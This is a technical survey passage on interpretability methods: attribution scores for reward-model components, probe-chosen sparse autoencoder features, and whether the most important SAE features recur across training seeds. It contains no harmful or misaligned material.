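Some scores don't involve an intervention. A reward model reads an answer and outputs one number that predicts how much people would like it, and developers use such models to train chatbots. The number is a weighted sum of the final activation, which is itself the sum of what every component has added to the residual stream. If one leaves the final normalisation aside,

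$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_u w^\top a_u + b ,$$

where $h_0$ is the input embedding, $a_u$ the output of component $u$, and $w$ and $b$ are fixed weights. The term $w^\top a_u$ is the component's direct contribution.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks of two reward models by this contribution and by patching, which swaps a block's output between a preferred answer and a rejected one. For the Skywork model on helpfulness, the two lists had no block in common at the top:

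| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

Averaged over three categories of answers, the rank correlation between patching scores and direct contributions was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Four of the six correlations were negative. Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, because patching all blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds to compute the direct contributions. The experiment therefore shows that the two scores can disagree badly, but not how often they do.

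Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, arguing that other paths can make up for a late MLP block but nothing can replace an early layer. This can't explain the result for MLP 31, because only the final normalisation and the weighted sum come after it. Swapping its output should change the reward by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. If MLP 31 adds about 5.6 to the reward of each answer, its direct contribution is large, its patching effect is close to zero, and both scores are correct. But if the 5.60 is already a difference between the two answers, the scores should nearly agree for this block, and the gap must have another cause.

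The patching scores also need to be interpreted with caution. Swapping the output of MLP 0 changed the reward by 30.31, but the rewards of two answers in this category differ by only 6.4 on average. Unless this pair was unusual, the swap probably did more than move the model from one answer towards the other. The first layers process the words themselves, so replacing their output may give later layers a mixture of two texts. Zhang and Nanda noted that the first MLP block of GPT-2 has a large effect on the output regardless of the task.

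The direct contribution measures how much each block adds to the final number. Patching measures how much that number would change if one block had processed the other answer, including the effects through later layers. Only patching can credit an early block for preparing information that later blocks use.

The disagreement can also be harmless if it involves only unimportant units. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IOI by passing the correct answer's logit backward through the network and compared the result with exact patching. The rank correlation was 0.39, but most of the disagreement was among about 900 heads with almost no effect. However, the method ignores competing tokens, so it misses the negative name movers, which are near the top of the ranking.

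### Features that a probe reads and features that the model uses

*Decodability is Not Causality*, which found little overlap between the features a probe reads and those the model is sensitive to, also compared ways of choosing 16 SAE features to ablate. The test was how often ablation flipped the model's true-or-false answer:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
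| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with the probe and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the probe list and the gradient list | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The alignment score is $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the feature's. It measures how much the feature would change the probe's output if it were active, but not whether it is active. The gradient score also leaves out the activation, so an inactive feature can rank high on either list. The gradient list's low score is therefore only weak evidence against attribution patching, which includes the activation.

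The best set in the table also started from the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* learned a weight for each feature so that the weights of a few features, multiplied by their activations, reproduced the probe's reading. Ablating the 16 features with the largest weights did nearly as much as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. So a probe can help find causal features, at least when its direction affects the model's answers, as it did here.

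A ranking by probe weight can also depend on how the probe is trained. With a different kind of probe on the same data, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher as regularisation (a penalty on large weights) got stronger, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. Their overlap with the top 30 from the unpenalised probe, measured by the Jaccard index, fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07.

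Some studies use only a probe to choose features. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) ranked SAE features by the size of their probe weights, then decided how many to keep by measuring how much altering them changed the same probe's output. This identifies the features that the probe depends on, but the language model may not use them.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* ranked features by how differently they activate on two sets of inputs. It kept the top half of the $k$ highest-ranked features and replaced the other half with features drawn at random from those ranked around and below the cutoff. Some of these mixed sets steered the model better than the original top $k$. Among many random sets, a few will do well by luck, but the result shows that the $k$ highest-ranked features are not always the best set of that size.

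### Fix a standard, report several scores or keep the overlap

Zhang and Nanda recommended using token replacement whenever possible and the logit difference as the metric. Much of the field has followed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the share of the logit difference recovered by a patch as a standard measure. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) uses the logit difference by default in its experiments, and reruns the search on three samples of data to report how stable the circuit is. A shared standard makes studies comparable and leaves researchers less room to try several methods and publish the most attractive result.

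Fixing only one choice leaves most of the disagreement. In Mahale's experiment, fixing only the metric lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, and fixing only the ablation lowered it to 70.1%. Fixing every choice would remove nearly all of it, but every study would then miss the same units. For example, if the standard had been to damage only the second mention of the repeated name, every study would have missed most of the name movers.

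*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises researchers to use several metrics, at least one of them roughly linear in the logits, and to keep the results in a table with a column for each metric. Mahale proposes turning such a comparison into a single number, the share of defensible combinations that lead to the most common conclusion:

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} ,$$

where $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations support conclusion $c$. An auditor could require 80% or more, and the IOI circuit reached only 41.1%. Nobody has to decide which method is right, but someone still has to decide which ones to count. Adding five variants of one metric gives that metric more votes. The calculation also treats zero and mean ablation as two attempts to answer one question. A table preserves the difference between them, so it is the better way to report a ranking.

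Some researchers combine scores instead. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) ranks components by the average of their noising and denoising effects. In the earlier examples $\max(a,b)$ and $\min(a,b)$, this average gives each unit one half, as the Shapley value does, so it does not distinguish the two functions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) combines two different scores for attention heads with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This favours heads that score well on both: a head with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.5. A geometric mean of noising and denoising effects would give zero to both units in either function.

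A stricter approach is to keep only the units on which the scores agree. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that the features on both of its lists flipped about twice as many answers as the top features from either list alone, so agreement filtered out many weak candidates. But the activation-aware set did better than the overlap, so one better score can be more useful than agreement between two poor ones. Keeping only the overlap also drops every unit that only one score can detect, such as a negative name mover that probability misses. The overlap works for a short list of units that are likely to matter, but not for a complete account of a behaviour.

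Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide what the circuit should do before choosing a method, and the same advice works for single units. In the induction test, a researcher who wants to know whether head 3 is needed at all can use zero ablation and check that this doesn't break the model. To learn whether head 3 signals to the feature that a token has been repeated, the researcher should replace the head's output with its average over prompts that contain no repetition.

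## Do the most important features return when the dictionary is retrained?

Noël's six dictionaries started from the same random weights, so feature 100 in one had a natural counterpart in the others. Training an SAE from a new seed removes this correspondence. Even if the language model, text and scoring method stay the same, a feature that ranked third in the first dictionary may have no equivalent in the new one. Researchers have mostly measured whether features return at all, and much less often whether they return near the top of the ranking.

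### Deciding when two features are the same

Researchers usually match features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which for directions of unit length is the dot product. Feature $i$ counts as shared with a second dictionary, whose directions are $d'_j$, if

$$\max_j \; d_i \cdot d'_j \;\ge\; 0.7 .$$

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two features that match at this level can still differ noticeably. But a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the best match for a random direction among 3,072 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.13.

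Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether matched features also behave alike. They looked at features of Pythia-70M dictionaries that had a match in every seed. On the same text, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03.

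Under the rule above, several features can claim the same partner. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, avoid this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They run it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. One-to-one pairing made little difference when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it. The set of matched features overlapped with the original set by 0.978, where 1 means the sets are identical.

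### How much of a dictionary returns

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the starting weights. When they compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. For two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a block in Pythia-160M, 42% did. They then trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia block and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

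Dictionaries shared fewer features when they were larger or had more active features per token, and more when they were trained longer. ReLU SAEs shared more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain why Leask and others had earlier found over 90% agreement in GPT-2 with small ReLU dictionaries. Features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865, where guessing gives 0.5), but its cosine similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

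According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries is weak evidence about what a new seed would produce.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that much higher consistency is attainable. They want researchers to report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and propose a measure called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). For two dictionaries with $n$ features each, it is the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

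$$\text{PW-MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\, d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \bigr| .$$

For TopK SAEs on language-model activations, with suitable choices of architecture and training, they report about 0.80.

An average cosine of 0.80 can't be compared directly with a sharing rate of 30%, because the same average can come from different sharing rates. PW-MCC is 0.80 if 70% of features match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.45, which gives a sharing rate of 70%, but it is also 0.80 if every feature matches at exactly 0.80, which gives a sharing rate of 100%. A PW-MCC of 0.80 requires at least a third of the features to be above the 0.7 threshold, so the dictionaries in this study must have shared a larger fraction of their features than the Llama dictionaries did. But PW-MCC gives almost no information about the top of a ranking. In a dictionary of 3,072 features, if the 50 most important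 ones all went from perfect matches to cosines of 0.2, PW-MCC would fall by only 0.013.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and that two different sums never produce the same vector. Then, if the data contain enough different combinations of features, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its features. They tested this on artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs of the right size recovered the concepts with an average cosine of 0.97, while standard SAEs reached 0.63. When the dictionary had 160 features for 80 concepts, its features still matched the true concepts well (0.95), but two runs agreed less (0.77), because each run learned different features from many good candidates.

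The theorem is a weak guide to real activations because SAEs never reconstruct them exactly. TopK's advantage also reverses on real activations. For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's features almost never recurred, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. The ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

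### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

A sharing rate describes a whole dictionary. To find out which features recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated the probability that each of its features reappears:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of the other 95 dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95} .$$

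On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. About 52%, called stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and about 10%, called unstable, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on ten times as many tokens, 10 billion in all, reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it seemed to level off.

Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling (for example, "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words"), while stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. A language model given only the descriptions could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy.

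The researchers removed $N$ random stable features in one test and $4N$ random unstable ones in another. They removed four times as many unstable features because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even though the unstable group therefore fired about 1.6 times as often in total, removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and next-token prediction. This is good evidence that the typical unstable feature matters little.

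Together, the directions of the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable features, and largely the same part in every dictionary, so the unstable features weren't simply noise. Features can fail to recur even when the space they span does. For example, suppose that one seed covers a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular features. A feature from another seed that points equally along all three lies entirely inside the region, but its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, so it counts as unshared.

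Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, placing 80 concepts in general positions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient to make features unstable but, as the researchers say, doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. Where one does, one can still rank the whole region by removing it as a group.

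### The top 50 features

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the most important features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole in most of the ten models they studied. They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds, and scored each feature by how much next-token loss increased when they subtracted it from the SAE's reconstruction, compared with the intact reconstruction. The table gives the share of features that had a match in another seed's dictionary, for the whole dictionary and for the highest-ranked features.

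| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | Whole dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10.0% | 5.5% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0% | 6.0% | 39.0% | 62.0% | 47.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 22.5% | 13.0% | 48.5% | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0% | 6.0% | 52.8% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0% | 4.0% | 55.5% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 39.5% | 63.2% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
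| Pythia-70M | 30.0% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 58.1% |

In the first five models, 4% to 13% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. (The paper's summary gives the top-50 range as 5% to 11%, which doesn't quite fit its per-model figures.) In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features that a researcher would study first had no match in another run's dictionary, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

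The problem is confined to a short stretch of the ranking. The GPT-2 figures imply that 66% of the features ranked 51st to 150th recurred, well above the average for the dictionary. The same calculation gives 81% for Pythia-6.9B. Over all features, the rank correlation between a feature's importance and whether it had a match was between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model, so more important features were slightly more likely to recur. This correlation doesn't measure how well two seeds' importance rankings agree.

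### One direction that an SAE can rebuild in many ways

Delisle and Tan trace the failure to massive activations, extremely large values that some models produce in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLP blocks write these values, which draw attention to the tokens where they occur. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most, and massive activations can make it account for nearly all of the variance. For example, if 2% of tokens have a value of 1,000 along one direction and the rest have 0, the variance along that direction is $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 1{,}000^2 = 19{,}600$. If all other directions together add 600, this direction accounts for 97% of the total, which is about PC1's actual share in GPT-2.

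An SAE minimises squared error, so it has to reconstruct this signal almost perfectly. It can do that with one feature that points along PC1, or with several that point partly along it. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u .$$

To rebuild a signal of size $a$ along $v$, both features take the activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$. With $a = 10$ and $\theta = 60°$, each has an activation of 10, and

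$$10\,d_+ + 10\,d_- = (5v + 8.66u) + (5v - 8.66u) = 10v .$$

The sideways parts cancel, and the reconstruction is exact. It would also be exact for another angle or another $u$. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, not their size, so nothing in its training favors one of these solutions, and the seed determines which one it learns. If a second run uses a direction $u'$ perpendicular to $u$, each of its features has a cosine of at most $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$ with those of the first run, so none of them match. The uniqueness theorem of Song and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it needs data with many different combinations of features, which a signal along one line doesn't supply.

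The same cancellation explains the high importance scores. Subtracting $10\,d_+$ from the reconstruction removes half of the signal along $v$ and leaves $-8.66u$ uncancelled. The squared error is $25 + 75 = 100$, the same as from removing both features. At $\theta = 75°$, removing one gives a squared error of 373, while removing both still gives 100. In Li and Janson's terms, much of the damage is spoofing, since the model receives a signal along $u$ that the original activation didn't contain. Hanna and Mueller's argument that zero is an SAE feature's normal value also fails here, because zero isn't normal for one of these features while its partners are active.

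Delisle and Tan measured how far each real feature points along PC1 by the squared cosine $a_j = (d_j \cdot v)^2$. The features fell into three groups:

- Features with almost no alignment, below about 0.01, recurred at the usual rate for the dictionary.
- Features with intermediate alignment, which they call tiles, almost never recurred (0% to 2.6%). Each dictionary had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its active features.
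- Features with an alignment above 0.6 recurred in every run. Half of the dictionaries had one or two, and the others had none.

In GPT-2, 94% of the top 50 features had intermediate alignment. The average cosine similarity between a top-50 feature and its best match in one other run was 0.18, not much higher than the 0.13 expected for random directions.

The researchers tested the cancellation by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the PC1 signal unchanged. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The figure was only 78% in Pythia-6.9B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B, so cancellation doesn't explain all of the damage in those models. The effects of removing features together are also consistent with cancellation. In GPT-2, the increases in loss from removing each of the top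 50 features separately add up to 4.8, while removing the 455 features most aligned with PC1 all at once increases loss by only 2.4.

The top features are important in that removing any one of them hurts the model's predictions. But the damage comes from breaking up a group of features that this particular SAE happened to form, so it would be a mistake to label such a feature and call it part of the model's computation.

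### Repairs

In one fix, Delisle and Tan compute $v$ from the training activations, remove the PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back when they insert the reconstruction into the model. Another fix keeps the existing dictionary but leaves out of the ranking every feature with an alignment of 0.01 or more, which excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recurred with each fix.

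| Model | Variance along PC1 | Original ranking | Aligned features excluded | PC1 removed before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
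| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Excluding features works about as well as retraining, which is useful to anyone who has only a finished dictionary. The new top features have smaller effects, with an average effect on the loss of 0.013 in GPT-2, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. But they were more useful in a test on subject-verb agreement, where the researchers chose five features from each top 50 and edited them to try to flip the model's choice between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the original ranking never produced a successful edit, while the corrected rankings succeeded 32% and 38% of the time. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen (9% at best), and no ranking produced a successful edit in Pythia-160M.

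Removing PC1 also improves the dictionary. When one direction dominates the variance, a high explained variance can hide poor reconstruction of everything else. The original Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Training without PC1 reduced the unexplained share to 22%.

A third repair adds a small penalty on the sum of activations to the training objective. In the example, two features at 60 degrees need a total activation of 20 to rebuild a signal of 10, while one aligned feature needs 10, so the penalty should favour the aligned feature. In GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 features recurred with a penalty of this kind, compared with 6.4% without it. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

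The explanation doesn't fully fit the results, though. The penalty increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300 instead of replacing them with a single one. They still made up 73% of the top 50, and most of them now recurred. The penalty evidently makes training runs with different seeds converge on the same set of features, which is more than the two-feature example predicts. It also needs tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with other training settings, a penalty of the same nominal strength left almost no features active, and the SAE reconstructed nothing outside PC1.

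The kind of SAE matters for the same reason. ReLU SAEs include this penalty by default, and their top-50 sharing rates were 95% to 100% in all eight models where Delisle and Tan trained them. In the strongly affected models, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens, and Delisle and Tan's version of JumpReLU had the same problem as TopK.

Some scoring choices raise the sharing rate without any change to the dictionary. Leaving the first token of each text out of the loss raised the top-50 sharing rate for GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%. This is a simple fix if the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where leaving that token out lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without that token. Replacing an active feature's value with another of its own positive values, instead of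 with zero, gave a sharing rate of 83% for GPT-2 but only 27.5% for Pythia-1.4B.

### The Gemma exception and released dictionaries

Across the ten models, the fraction of the top 50 features that recurred fell as PC1's share of the variance rose, with a correlation of −0.93. The two Gemma models have the least variance along PC1 and the most reproducible top features. The same pattern appears within one model. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 recurred with no repair.

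The Gemma result depends on the score, however. Ranking by ablation gives largely the same top features after retraining, but ranking by activation times gradient may not. When Delisle and Tan used the gradient score, summing absolute values over tokens, only 16% of the top 50 features in Gemma-2-9B and 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B had a match in another run. Removing PC1 before training raised these figures to 46.5% and 63%, still far below those for ablation.

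The researchers didn't retrain the published dictionaries, so it isn't clear how many have unreliable top features. They compared each dictionary's reconstruction error outside PC1 with its total error. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs the two were nearly equal, probably because steps such as normalising each token's activation reduce the influence of extreme values. In Gemma Scope 2 the error outside PC1 was typically about twice the total error.

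### Are the two GPT-2 results compatible?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter little, but Delisle and Tan found that nearly all of the most important features are unstable. Both studies included TopK SAEs with 64 active features at almost the same place in GPT-2.

The sampling explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Removing random unstable features measures how much a typical one matters, and a few exceptions could still fill the top of a ranking. But doubling the size of a GPT-2 dictionary left the number of tiles at about 65, so the roughly 1,600 unstable features in the larger dictionary might include a similar number. A random draw of 400 would then contain about 16 tiles. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, removing a single top-50 feature raises the loss by about 0.1 on average, so removing 16 tiles should have raised it noticeably.

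The reconstruction scores suggest another explanation. Delisle and Tan report that their GPT-2 SAEs explain 99.6% of the variance, mainly because PC1 holds 97% of it. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explain 89%, which is too low for an SAE that reconstructs PC1 accurately if PC1 holds 97% of the variance. Either PC1 was much weaker in their activations or their SAEs reconstructed it badly, and in both cases their dictionaries would probably contain fewer tiles or none. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained on a billion tokens of web text, while Delisle and Tan reused five million tokens of Wikipedia text many times, and longer training makes dictionaries more alike. Neither team tested the other's setup, so this explanation remains a guess.

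Outside the tiles, the results consistently link importance with reproducibility. The rank correlation between the two is positive in all ten models. With PC1 removed, the ten most important features recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary in every model. The tiles only partly fit the idea of a reproducible region. On a scale where 1 means that two seeds' PC1-aligned features span the same space, agreement was 0.36 for Qwen, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces of the same size. For GPT-2 it was 0.68, compared with 0.59. A high score is therefore usually mild evidence that a feature will return, provided the feature isn't helping to rebuild a dominant direction.

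A feature that recurs in another dictionary may rank far lower there. In the agreement test, Delisle and Tan looked for counterparts of the five edited features only among another seed's top 50. The average cosine was between 0.83 and 0.97 in five models, after they excluded the aligned features, and using the counterparts gave nearly the same success rates. The features chosen for this task therefore stayed near the top, but five features per model are too few to establish how stable the rest of the ranking is.

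### Predicting recurrence from one training run

Training several dictionaries to find out which features recur takes a lot of computation, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict this from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other dictionaries and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one, which makes the prediction easier. A simple classifier then used six statistics from one dictionary: how often a feature is active, how strongly it activates, how much the reconstruction error rises without it, the size of its encoder weights, its encoder bias, and its neighbor crowding, which is the average cosine between the feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

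With 64 active features per token, the classifier scored a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, 61.0% for activation frequency alone, and 81.6% for neighbor crowding alone. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to offer many equally good choices. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold concepts important enough for every run to learn many features for them.

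The classifier also worked on other models without new training, once the researchers had put each statistic on the new model's scale:

| Model | Classifier trained on Pythia-70M | Classifier trained on the same model | Activation frequency alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 84.6% | 85.2% | 57.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 81.9% | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2 small | 77.2% | 82.3% | 49.4% |

Without the rescaling, the score for GPT-2 was 41.4%, worse than guessing, because a feature's effect on the reconstruction error varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M. The first token, which Lim and colleagues kept in their data, may be partly responsible, since its activation in GPT-2 is 34 times as large as a typical token's. The classifier also transferred badly from an early stage of training to a late one (69.7%), and predictions were weaker with 256 active features per token (70.8%),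 where only 3.4% of the dictionary was stable.

These figures are averages over all the features the researchers could label, so a classifier could reach 87% and still misjudge the 50 features ranked most important. Nobody has tested the classifier on those features. Alignment with PC1 also requires only one dictionary and the activations it was trained on, and it has been tested successfully on the top 50 in GPT-2. Excluding 2.3% of the features based on their alignment raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 5.5% to 77.5%.
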